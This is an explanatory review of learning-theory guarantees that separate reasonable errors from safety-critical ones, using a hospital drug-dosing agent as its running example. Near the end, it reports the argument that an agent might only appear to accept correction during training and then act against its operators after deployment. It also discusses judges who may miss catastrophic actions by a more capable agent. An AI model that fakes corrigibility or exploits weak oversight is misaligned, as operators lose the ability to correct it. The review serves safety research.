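# Learning guarantees that separate reasonable errors from safety-critical errors

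## The problem and the learning theory it starts from

Learning theory is the branch of computer science concerned with proving in advance how well a program that learns from experience will perform. Its theorems usually put a limit on errors, either in total or on average per decision. Nearly all of them treat all errors alike or assume that good performance later can make up for any error now. Such guarantees suit a spam filter, but they are much less suitable for a program that keeps learning while it controls something people cannot repair.

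A more useful guarantee for such a program would separate reasonable errors from safety-critical ones. A *reasonable error* is one that nobody could expect a competent agent with the same information to avoid. A *safety-critical error* causes harm that no later behaviour can repair. The guarantee would allow reasonable errors and correctable errors, but keep safety-critical errors below a stated bound for as long as the agent runs. Nobody has a general theory that provides this guarantee. Much of the partial progress builds on online learning theory, which studies learners that must perform while they learn.

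Suppose a hospital installs an agent that sets drug doses. It makes 1,000 decisions a day, or a million in a little under three years, and keeps adjusting to what happens to its patients. Its errors range from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. Someone can correct the typo the next morning, but the overdose may kill the patient within the hour. Both errors are examples from *Learning Theory*, a page in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

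### The online protocol and regret

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes online learning as a series of rounds. In round t the learner receives a question xₜ, gives an answer pₜ, sees the correct answer yₜ, and suffers a loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) that measures how far apart the two answers are. For yes/no questions the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the total loss is the number of mistakes. For the dosing agent, the question might be a patient's record, and the answer whether the standard dose is safe. There is no separate training phase, so every round counts equally, including the first. The theory requires no assumptions about where the questions come from. They may be random, or an adversary may pick each one after seeing the learner's earlier answers.

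Against an adversary that strong, a bare count of mistakes is hopeless, because the adversary can wait for each answer and declare the opposite correct. Theorists therefore give the learner a *hypothesis class*, a known set of candidate rules that map questions to answers. In the *realizable* case one of these rules really did produce every correct answer, and the aim is a *mistake bound*: a limit on the total number of wrong answers, whatever the order of the questions. In the *agnostic* case the truth may lie outside the class. No finite mistake bound exists then, as Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, point out, so the theory measures the learner against the best rule in the class, picked with hindsight. The gap is the *regret*. For a class H and T rounds,

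Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over h in H of Σₜ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ).

Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. In most of the literature, sublinear regret counts as success.

Even low regret requires a restriction on the adversary. Suppose the class contains just two rules, "always yes" and "always no". An adversary that contradicts every answer causes T mistakes in T decisions, while the better of the two rules makes at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. Shalev-Shwartz credits this argument to Cover. The usual solution is to let the learner randomise and make the adversary fix the correct answer before the random draw. A learner with a finite class can then keep its expected regret below √(½ T ln|H|), where |H| is the number of rules. With 1,024 rules and a million decisions, this bound is about 1,860 more mistakes than the best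 rule makes, or fewer than two per thousand decisions.

### Halving: at most ten mistakes

The realizable case allows far more. Take 1,024 hypotheses, one of them true. For the dosing agent they could be 1,024 possible cut-offs on a blood test, above which the standard dose becomes dangerous. A learner that follows any rule consistent with the answers so far may err 1,023 times, since each mistake is sure to eliminate only one rule. The halving algorithm does much better by taking a vote. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, a founding paper of the field, sets it out:

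1. Keep a list of every hypothesis that agrees with all the correct answers so far.
2. When a question arrives, give the answer that most hypotheses on the list give.
3. On seeing the correct answer, strike out every hypothesis that disagrees with it.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, the majority vote was wrong, so at least half of the hypotheses on the list are removed. The true hypothesis is never removed. If the list starts with 1,024 hypotheses, only the true one can remain after ten mistakes, so an eleventh is impossible. For any finite class H, the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, regardless of the number of rounds. Halving can be slow because the vote includes every remaining hypothesis. For cut-offs, though, the algorithm only has to check which side of the middle candidate the patient falls on, and *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024)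 gives thresholds of this kind as a case where halving runs efficiently.

### Random patients and adversarial patients

Counting hypotheses is a crude way to measure how hard a class is to learn, and it gives no bound when the cut-off can be any real number. Learning theory has finer measures, and cut-offs on a line are a clear example of how they differ.

The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of questions for which its rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs it is 1. A single patient can fall on either side of a cut-off, but no cut-off declares the dose dangerous for the patient with the lower of two readings and safe for the patient with the higher. The number of random examples needed to learn a good rule grows with the VC dimension, so a modest number of random patients is enough to place the cut-off well.

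The *Littlestone dimension* measures how hard a class is to learn when an adversary chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It is the largest number of questions the adversary can ask while keeping both answers to each one possible, whatever the earlier answers were. For 1,024 cut-offs it is exactly 10, because the adversary can ask about the middle candidate, contradict the learner, and repeat this on the half that remains. If the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can ask about ½, then ¼ or ¾, and keep halving the remaining interval without end. The adversary can therefore force a mistake in every round, even though the same class is easy to learn from random patients.

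Littlestone refined halving into a "standard optimal algorithm" that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, and he proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. In the agnostic setting, the best achievable regret is of order √(dT), where d is the same dimension. Ben-David and colleagues came within a logarithmic factor of this for yes/no questions, and *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) proves the √(dT) bound for any number of possible answers, even infinitely many.

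### What a count of mistakes leaves out

If the dosing agent runs the halving algorithm and one of its 1,024 cut-offs is the true one, it will make at most ten mistakes in a million decisions. The bound does not restrict which mistakes these are or when they occur. All ten could be doses withheld for no good reason, or nine could be withheld doses and the tenth a fatal dose. Littlestone noted that an adversary can repeat one instance any number of times at the start and only then present instances that the learner cannot yet handle. The agent could therefore make no mistakes for two years and still make all ten afterwards.

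Assigning larger losses to worse errors gives the learner an incentive to avoid them, but it barely improves the guarantee. Suppose an overdose has a loss of 1 and a typo has a loss of 0.00001. For losses between 0 and 1, and a learner that is told every rule's loss after each round, Shalev-Shwartz proves a regret bound of 2√(T ln|H|). With the numbers above, the bound is about 5,300, which allows about 5,300 more overdoses than the best rule would have caused. Raising the loss for an overdose from 1 to a million also multiplies the bound by a million, so it still allows the same number of extra overdoses.

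The formula for regret has a more basic problem. Both of its sums run over the questions the learner actually met. This is harmless for a rain forecaster, because forecasts do not change the weather. But the dosing agent's decisions affect which questions it meets next. If a patient dies of an overdose, for example, the agent cannot give that patient a corrected dose later. The formula scores the best rule on the questions that followed from the agent's decisions, rather than on those that would have followed from the rule's own decisions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that under this comparison, and with bounded rewards, a catastrophe (their word for an irreparable error) is impossible by definition.

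### One run, without resets

A *lifelong agent* learns while it acts, in a single run with no resets and no fixed end. The dosing agent is a lifelong agent, and its inputs change as it works, such as when the hospital buys new drugs, an epidemic brings in patients of a kind the agent has rarely treated, or a ward for premature infants opens.

Most guarantees for agents that act rule this situation out. They come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the usual regret bounds by what they assume. Some divide time into episodes, and the agent either starts afresh after each one or takes past disasters as given. Others assume that the environment contains no *traps*, states from which the agent can never recover good performance. In practice, these bounds therefore apply only where no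 mistake is fatal or where many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for sublinear regret over broad classes of environments even tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they explore partly at random. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, finds the same flaw in the more deliberate strategy of favouring options that might turn out well. That strategy assumes that later gains will offset early mistakes.

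A hospital could let the agent make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator first, which helps to the extent that the simulator is faithful. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet novel situations once deployed, and that it will probably never see exactly the same state twice in the real world.

The unknown length of the run matters because small risks accumulate. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error in a million decisions is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the run goes on. A bound for the whole run therefore requires the risk per decision to fall over time, quickly enough for the sum to stay small. The agent also changes during the run, and AISI writes that guarantees obtained in initial training are "moot if they wash out after a week of user interaction".

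### Heaven or Hell

Even a perfectly designed learner faces what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0, whatever the agent does afterwards.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier work on idealised learning agents, contains a short proof that no learner can guarantee a good result. The proof uses two worlds that are identical except that the actions have swapped roles. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect a reward of m over m steps. A learner cannot tell the worlds apart before its first action, so it must pick action A with the same probability p in both. Compared with the informed agent, it loses (1 − p)m on average in the world where A is the good action and pm in the world where A is the bad one. These losses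 add up to m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more. This loss, called regret, therefore grows linearly with m in at least one of the worlds, whatever the algorithm and however fast the computer. The learner finds out which world it is in after a single action, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge to get the reward.

Adding a safe third action, such as continuing a patient's current treatment, does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent can neither ignore an untried action nor safely try it. An untried drug might cure the patient, so an agent that never gives it may miss that benefit forever, in which case its regret is again linear. Giving the drug, however, might kill the patient.

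*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests counting an agent's wrong first step as one error instead of m lost rewards, since a single wrong decision made with too little information deserves little blame. By that standard the error is reasonable, but it is also safety-critical, so an error can belong to both classes. Plaut and colleagues object to any scoring that takes the damage as given and looks only at what the agent does next. Under such scoring, an agent in Hell counts as a success because all of its remaining actions are equally good.

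Trial alone is not enough, so Kosoy concludes that the agent needs information from another source. Kosoy adds that the necessary knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The remaining problem is getting it into the agent, either as a formal specification or through a human the agent can consult.

How far any such approach can go is an open problem. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for learners that earn high reward without ever making a catastrophic decision. AISI, through its Alignment Project, asks how to deploy AI systems where a single error could cause large-scale harm, and notes that online training offers only an average-case regret bound. The most demanding version of AISI's question combines the difficulties above. It requires an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear even when the environment contains traps and the truth may lie outside the hypothesis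 class. AISI says it knows of no prior work on this version.

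## Deciding which errors are reasonable and which are safety-critical

An error is reasonable if a competent agent could not have foreseen it, and safety-critical if nobody can repair the harm. An error can be both, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, only one of the two, or neither. The hospital's dosing agent could make all four kinds of error.

| | Someone can repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
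|---|---|---|
| **A competent agent would have foreseen it** | The agent overlooks the patient's weight and orders too little painkiller. A nurse notices the pain and gives the rest. | The agent misplaces a decimal point and orders a hundredfold overdose. The patient dies within the hour. |
| **No competent agent would have foreseen it** | A patient with no recorded allergies gets a rash from an antibiotic. The ward changes the drug and the rash clears. | The standard dose kills a patient with a genetic variant that nobody has yet described. |

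The hospital can tolerate the weak painkiller and the rash if the agent learns from them, but it needs a strict bound on hundredfold overdoses. The case of the unknown variant is harder to classify because the patient died even though the agent did nothing wrong.

### Harm that nobody could foresee or repair

Suppose one person in 200,000 carries the variant, and nothing in the record distinguishes carriers from other patients. If the agent gives the standard dose to a million patients, it will kill about five of them, and the chance that it kills at least one is over 99%. A better learning algorithm would not help, since the necessary information is missing. An agent that never gave the drug would avoid these deaths but leave a million people untreated. So nobody can promise that an agent that treats these patients will cause no deaths.

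A designer can make a weaker promise that bounds the probability of such deaths, given an assumption about the world, for example that no approved drug has a hidden fatal reaction in more than one patient in 100,000. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a post that argues for formal methods with checkable proofs, accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to rule out a catastrophe caused by an unfortunate coincidence, and aims for guaranteed bounds on probability instead. A designer can also promise that the agent will cause few deaths beyond those that a well-informed doctor would have caused.

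An agent can sometimes avoid harm it cannot foresee by recognising that a situation is unfamiliar and asking for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot cannot tell whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, because its training data fit all three. But it may be able to tell that it has never seen a vase before and ask someone. Similarly, a dosing agent may not know what a new drug does to premature infants but still recognise that it has never treated one. Giving the drug without asking is then a foreseeable error, even though the particular injury is not foreseeable. Asking for help in unfamiliar cases would still leave the deaths that occur in cases that look entirely familiar.

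The designer also has to decide whether to count these remaining deaths. Leaving them out allows a very small bound, but the hospital cannot tell from it how many patients will die. Including them keeps the bound at or above five per million in this example. It is best to state both figures.

### Christiano's two conditions

Several researchers have proposed criteria for sorting errors. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. In his model, a judge reads a *transcript* of everything the agent observed and did. The judge should mark the transcript as catastrophic only if two conditions hold:

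1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The agent's observations are plausible, in the sense that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

A hundredfold overdose for a patient with an ordinary record meets both conditions. The death from the unknown variant does not meet the first, because the standard dose was a good decision. The second condition matters mostly in training, where Christiano lets the judge assess invented transcripts as well as real ones. Without this condition, an adversary could invent a record that no hospital would produce, such as one full of contradictions, and count whatever dose followed as a catastrophe.

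Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything computable. For any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment then produces it regardless of what the agent does. In one such environment, a hospital patient dies at noon whatever dose the agent orders. No policy is safe there, so the problem has no solution.

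Shah thought the theory could either limit what the environment can do or have the judge assess the agent's actions as well as the outcomes. A commenter called rmoehn replied that Christiano had already chosen to assess actions, since his judge sees them and his first condition concerns the decision. Shah answered that such a judge would in practice be assessing whether the agent's actions would foreseeably cause something bad. The method would then prevent only foreseeable catastrophes, and Shah thought the post should have said so. rmoehn agreed and suggested a reason to accept this narrower aim: an agent charged with preventing every catastrophe would spend much of its effort on predicting and preventing them instead of on its task.

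Shah's argument is sound, so Christiano's guarantee does not cover the deaths from the unknown variant. *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, a set of notes on the same model, also accepts this: "We can't label all bad outcomes as catastrophes." A hospital that wants a figure for those deaths has to take Shah's other option and limit the environment, for instance by assuming a maximum rate of hidden reactions.

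### Irreversible and irreparable harm

Christiano does not define a catastrophically bad decision in detail. Counting every irreversible decision as catastrophic would cover far too much, because every injection is irreversible, including the correct ones. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable", because people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot reverse. After an opioid overdose, for example, a nurse cannot remove the drug from the patient's body, but a prompt dose of naloxone blocks its effects.

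Whether an error is repairable therefore depends on the ward as well as the dose. An opioid overdose is repairable when a nurse is watching and the antidote is in the cupboard, but the same overdose may be fatal at night in a clinic that has run out of the antidote. Repair also has a deadline. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a post on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions to a human advisor, models this by dividing states into "dangerous" ones, in which a catastrophe is impending, and "safe" ones, in which someone has averted it. A patient who has received an overdose but can still be saved in the next twenty minutes is in a dangerous state.

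The formal notion of a trap is not enough to identify safety-critical errors, because it concerns only whether the agent's performance can recover. An agent that kills one patient can still treat every later patient perfectly, so its average performance can recover and the death does not count as a trap. A designer who wants a guarantee that protects patients has to explicitly specify that a patient's death is irreparable.

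### What the agent could have foreseen

One convenient test of whether an error was reasonable is whether a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the same situation, would have made it too. Some regret bounds for agents that ask for help compare the agent's performance with a mentor's. In the hospital, the mentor could be the senior pharmacist. The test correctly classes the death from the unknown variant as a reasonable error, since the pharmacist would have given the same dose. But it also classes as reasonable every overdose that the pharmacist would have ordered because of tiredness or outdated training. Plaut advises agents to leave unavoidable risks to a supervisor, who may still decide to take them. The supervisor is then responsible for that decision, but it may still be a bad one.

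*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* contains a partial remedy. The post is about guarantees for an AI that can avert catastrophes its human operator cannot avert alone. The advisor has to act sensibly only in safe states and may lose some long-term value in dangerous ones, but an advisor who is careless in a safe state still breaks the assumption. The resulting regret bound depends on how often catastrophes threaten and how long the best policy takes to avert them.

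Foreseeability can also be defined without a mentor, relative to a class of hypotheses. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, lets each hypothesis h assign to a situation x a set h(x) of possible outcomes, where the usual theory allows only one. The learner also predicts a set, α. If y is the outcome that occurs and h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

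The predicted set must contain what happened, and it must contain nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose recovery and nausea are the only possible results of a dose. If the agent predicts only recovery and the patient has nausea, the agent has made what Kosoy calls an *overconfidence* mistake. If the agent adds death to the set, it makes an *underconfidence* mistake, and it may withhold a useful drug as a result.

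In this setting, an outcome is foreseeable if someone who knew the true hypothesis would have listed it as possible. The agent does not know the true hypothesis at first, so it will make some mistakes even if it learns as well as possible. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes any learner can guarantee over N predictions is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. Learning which outcomes are impossible can take many mistakes, because an observation can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is impossible. In one of Kosoy's examples, a class of n hypotheses can force n − 1 mistakes, which is 1,023 mistakes for 1,024 hypotheses. If each of 1,024 hypotheses gives a single answer, the halving algorithm makes at most ten.

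Sets of possible outcomes are a crude way to describe medical risks, though, because they leave out how likely each outcome is. Almost any drug can kill somebody, so death belongs in almost every set, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. Kosoy prefers sets because it is not always clear what a probability means when the process that generates the data keeps changing. Probabilities can also be much harder to learn.

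A more serious problem is that the designer chooses the class. If no hypothesis in it includes drug interactions, every death from an interaction is unforeseeable by definition. Kosoy's theorems avoid this case by assuming that the true hypothesis belongs to the class. A *prior*, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, has a milder version of this problem, because the designer can assign a real danger too low a probability.

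Whether an error is reasonable also depends on the source of the agent's uncertainty. Plaut distinguishes irreducible uncertainty, as with a coin flip, from uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning more. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 100,000 and no test can identify that patient, the uncertainty is irreducible. If the agent does not know whether the drug is safe for infants, it could ask a specialist, and ignorance is a poor excuse when asking is easy. Irreducible uncertainty does not always excuse an error either. A drug that kills one patient in ten is a terrible treatment for a headache, even for the patients who survive. New technology can also make uncertainty reducible. Once a laboratory develops a test for the genetic variant that causes a fatal reaction, a death that would have looked like bad luck becomes a failure to check.

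### The reasonable person

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes judging AI systems the way the American legal system often judges people, by asking what a reasonable person would have done under similar circumstances. Rane argues that researchers should study what types of mistakes AI systems make as well as how many, and uses court cases to show how the standard works.

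The reasonable person can be more careful than the average person. Texting at the wheel is unreasonable, for example, even though average drivers sometimes do it. Likewise, an overdose by the dosing agent is not excusable just because pharmacists often make the same mistake. The reasonable person standard therefore corrects the main fault of the mentor comparison.

The standard is also objective. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. The haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's property. He argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee this, and the court rejected the defence. By the same reasoning, the maker of a dosing agent could not excuse a death from a drug interaction on the grounds that the agent's hypotheses did not include interactions.

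A third case concerns how much detail a person has to foresee. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. Similarly, if the dosing agent skips a required check on a dangerous drug and an unforeseeable software fault then turns the order into an overdose, the overdose still counts as foreseeable.

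The standard also protects the agent. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about police force, the court asked what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done and refused to judge with hindsight. Similarly, discovering the genetic variant later would not make the earlier standard doses negligent.

Rane also applies the standard to the people responsible for the agent. If certain models are known to behave erratically, that behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and people should deploy those models only with reasonable precautions, if at all. The hospital may therefore have been able to foresee an overdose that the agent could not.

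This standard is hard to use in a theorem mainly because courts have resisted putting a number on it. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told the jury that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the decision and called the concept "inherently qualitative". Reasonable conduct also varies from place to place. Rane gives the example of an AI system that is built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks and may not distinguish a poacher from a farmer protecting livestock. A designer can still use the legal standard to decide particular cases and then turn those decisions into explicit rules, but any theorem would be about the rules rather than the standard itself.

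### Several acceptable answers

A reasonable pharmacist would often accept several doses for the same patient. If the textbook dose is 500 mg, 480 mg may do just as well, and recording it as an error would be wrong. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) counts an answer as an error only if it lies outside the set of acceptable answers.

In the agnostic case, they show that the learner's regret depends on the feedback it gets. If the learner sees the whole acceptable set after each answer, its regret stays constant for some classes. If it sees one acceptable answer and finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T for any class whose relevant dimension is finite. If it sees one acceptable answer but never finds out whether its own was acceptable, its regret can grow in proportion to T, even with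 three hypotheses.

A mentor who only demonstrates gives this last, weakest kind of feedback. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, show by example that it can mislead a learner even when the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. In a hospital version of their example, the agent can continue a treatment, raise the dose or lower it. Under most hypotheses, continuing is acceptable for every patient, and so is exactly one of the two changes, depending on the patient. Under one further hypothesis, continuing is never acceptable, but raising and lowering always are. If the mentor always changes the dose, the agent can't tell whether continuing would have been acceptable. If the agent continues, it may be wrong for every patient, and if it changes the dose, it may have to learn the right direction for each patient separately. It therefore cannot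 reliably learn to act well from these demonstrations, however many it sees. A single complete list of acceptable options would solve the problem, as would a single answer about whether continuing is acceptable.

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, an agent may need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with up to three acceptable answers per case, halving the tolerated error rate can multiply the number of demonstrations needed by about eight. If the mentor lists every acceptable answer for each case, the number roughly doubles. A mentor teaching an agent which doses are acceptable should therefore label the agent's own proposals or list the alternatives, as well as demonstrate.

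These models still treat all unacceptable answers alike. An order for 300 mg and an order for 50,000 mg both lie outside the set of acceptable answers, so a safety guarantee needs a second set containing only the orders that risk irreparable harm.

### Difficulties in applying the criteria

The severity of an error often becomes clear only afterwards. It is best to follow the courts and classify an order by the harm it risked when the agent made it. A hundredfold overdose that a nurse intercepts is then still a safety-critical error, and the hospital can learn from near misses rather than deaths. But somebody has to estimate in advance how bad each order could be, and nobody knows how to do this in the general case. AISI asks whether theory can bound the largest harm that a system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about an adversary's power, and says it knows of no prior work on this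 question.

Small errors can also add up to a large harm. Suppose the agent sets the dose of a kidney-straining drug slightly too high every day. The ward could repair the damage from any single dose, but after some months the kidneys fail. According to *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, harm from many small steps is outside the scope of Christiano's model. A designer can partly address this by adding running totals to the patient's record. The order that would take the total past a safe limit is then safety-critical in its own right. This works less well when the harm is spread over many people. Each antibiotic prescription may be right for the patient who gets it, while together the prescriptions breed resistant bacteria and make the drug useless. The hospital would need a limit on total use, which the agent cannot work out from any one patient's record.

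The judge may be less able than the agent. Christiano acknowledges that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. He wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and can understand what the agent is doing. Such a team can spend days on a decision that the agent made in a second. But its AI members may also fail, and Plaut points out that an AI supervisor that generalises wrongly brings back the original problem. A hospital can partly protect itself by treating an order as safety-critical whenever the judge does not understand it. This makes the agent less useful, and the loss grows as the agent becomes more capable than its judges.

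The meaning of "reasonable" also changes as agents improve. If next year's agent can predict reactions that today's cannot, some deaths that are excusable now will become errors that any competent agent should avoid. Rane welcomes society's ability to revise its idea of reasonable conduct, but a theorem needs a fixed definition, and a lifelong agent may run for years. The designer can solve this by defining reasonable errors relative to the knowledge and tests available on a stated date, with the hospital revising the list at regular intervals. Every revision will move some orders from acceptable to forbidden, so someone has to check that the proof still holds for the new list.

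### Can catastrophe avoidance be separated from the task?

Some critics doubt that there is a separate set of safety-critical decisions. If an agent does something important, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, almost every judgement it makes affects whether a catastrophe happens. Dividing the work into many small decisions, with several copies of the agent voting on each, protects against independent errors but not against errors with a common cause. A dosing agent with a wrong model of kidney function would repeat its mistake for every patient with kidney disease, and all its copies would vote the same way. The importance of one decision can also depend on others. For example, overlooking a patient's penicillin allergy causes harm only if the agent chooses penicillin.

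An agent may not need to know exactly where catastrophe begins if it stays far away. For example, a rule against giving more than twice the usual maximum dose for a patient's weight prevents every hundredfold overdose, and the agent can follow it without understanding how kidneys work. This approach works only if keeping such a margin does not make the task much harder, and if training can distinguish agents that keep it from agents that do not. The first condition fails when caution is itself dangerous. A patient with sepsis can die if the agent withholds antibiotics, so no option is far from catastrophe. Separating reasonable errors from safety-critical ones is therefore plausible when a crude rule is enough to identify the harm, but doubtful when the agent's task is to prevent a catastrophe.

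In the discussion of Christiano's post, Shah initially raised a different doubt, suggesting that an agent that accepts correction from its operators would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, even if it were not very capable. He accepted Wei Dai's reply that, without a worst-case guarantee, the agent might only appear to accept correction during training and then act against its operators after deployment. Operators therefore can't rely on an agent's good intentions instead of a bound on safety-critical errors, because they may need the bound to establish that the agent has those intentions.

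### Writing the classification down

A designer can settle most of these questions before attempting any theorem. For the dosing agent, the procedure could be as follows:

1. **Choose what to judge.** Judge each order separately, but add running totals to the record so that gradual harm becomes visible. Set limits on total use for drugs such as antibiotics.
2. **List the irreparable harms.** For each kind of harm, write down who could repair it, with what, and how quickly. If the ward cannot do this in time, the harm is irreparable there.
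3. **Fix what the agent should know.** List the information in the record, the tests and advice the agent can ask for, and the dangers that a competent pharmacist would consider. Put a date on the list. Missing hypotheses in the agent's software do not shorten it.
4. **Sort the possible orders.** For each record x, define a set A(x) of acceptable orders and a set F(x) of forbidden orders, which carry a foreseeable risk of irreparable harm above a stated level. That level may depend on how ill the patient is, because doing nothing can also kill. Count "give nothing" as an order. All orders outside both sets are correctable errors.
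5. **Count the remaining deaths separately.** Some patients will die after an order in A(x). Estimate how many, and state the assumption behind the estimate.
6. **Appoint the judge.** The judge sees the record and the order but not the outcome. If the judge cannot decide whether an order belongs in F(x), it goes in F(x).
7. **Try it on old cases.** Give two judges the same past orders, including near misses, and have them work independently. Wherever they disagree, rewrite the definitions and try again.

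## Choosing what the guarantee bounds

Once the hospital has a list of forbidden orders, it still has to decide what to limit. Let Zₜ be 1 if the agent's decision number t is a safety-critical error and 0 otherwise, and let N be the sum of the Zₜ over T decisions. A designer could make any of four promises about these errors.

| Promise | Formula | What it permits in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
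| **Low average rate** | N/T ≤ α | With α = 0.1%, 1,000 errors |
| **Low expected total** | E[N] ≤ d | With d = 0.01, an average of one error per hundred runs of this length |
| **Low probability of any error** | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ d | With d = 0.01, a 1% chance of a run with errors, and any number of errors in that run |
| **Low total weighted by severity** | E[Σₜ sₜZₜ] ≤ W | With W = 0.01, a death weighted 1 and a lost kidney weighted 0.1, an average of one death or ten lost kidneys per hundred runs |

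Here E is the average over all the ways the run could go, P is a probability, and sₜ is the severity of an error at decision t.

A low expected total implies a low probability of any error, because every run with errors has at least one, but a low probability of error does not imply a low expected total. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's software has a fault that kills every patient with a certain rare kidney disease, and 100 such patients arrive. The chance of at least one death is 1%, but the expected number of deaths is 1. The agent satisfies the third promise with d = 0.01 but misses the second by a factor of 100. The second promise is usually better for the hospital, since the hundredth death matters as much as the first. The third suits harms that can happen only once.

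The weighted guarantee also limits the worst errors, since the chance of any error of severity s or more is at most W/s. With W = 0.01, an error that kills a hundred patients at once, weighted 100, has a chance of at most one in 10,000. But someone has to choose the weights, and the guarantee treats ten lost kidneys as equal to one death. Training the agent to minimize weighted errors does not by itself provide this guarantee. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, points out that such training sets no explicit limit on the probability of the serious error. A hospital that does not want to trade one harm against another can set a separate limit for each.

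### The risk per decision

When regret is sublinear, average regret per decision approaches zero, but total regret can keep growing. If an agent's regret after T decisions is √T and the reference policy makes no safety-critical errors, the agent may still make 1,000 of them in a million decisions. After four million decisions, it may have made 2,000, even though its average rate has halved.

The earlier agent with an independent one-in-a-million risk per decision is a thousand times safer than that, yet its lifetime risk was still 63%. To bring the lifetime risk down to 1%, the risk per decision, p, has to satisfy

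1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.01,

which gives p ≈ 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million. The same figure is safe to use when the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If a hundred hospitals run copies of the agent and the 1% has to cover all of them, each decision may carry a risk of only one in ten billion.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

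Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the third promise into the agent's objective. The payoff μₜ at step t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which equals its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

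Multiplying probabilities normally requires independent events, and a learning agent's errors are rarely independent. Conditioning each step's probability on "no catastrophe before" removes this requirement, because the chance that two steps both go well is always the chance that the first goes well times the chance that the second goes well given that the first did. The same rule extends to any number of steps.

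In the kidney example, the first patient with the disease has a 99% chance of surviving. If that patient survives, the software cannot have the fault, so all the later patients are safe. The product is 0.99 × 1 × 1 × …, which gives the correct answer of 99%. Without the condition, each of the 100 patients has a 99% chance of surviving, and multiplying these chances gives 37%, which is far too low.

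Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They aim to make it subconstant, meaning that the total gap goes to zero as the run gets longer, and their algorithm achieves this by asking the mentor for help. The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. As with any comparison with a mentor, low regret means only that the agent does not do much worse than the mentor.

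Earlier work by Barman and colleagues has a similar but weaker goal. It bounds regret for the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product over T steps. Plaut and colleagues note that this drives only the average chance of catastrophe per step to zero. A geometric mean of 0.999999 over a million steps amounts to only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even a risk per step of c/T, which shrinks as the run gets longer, is not enough. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches e^(−c) for long runs, so doubling the length of a long run while halving the risk per step barely changes the overall risk.

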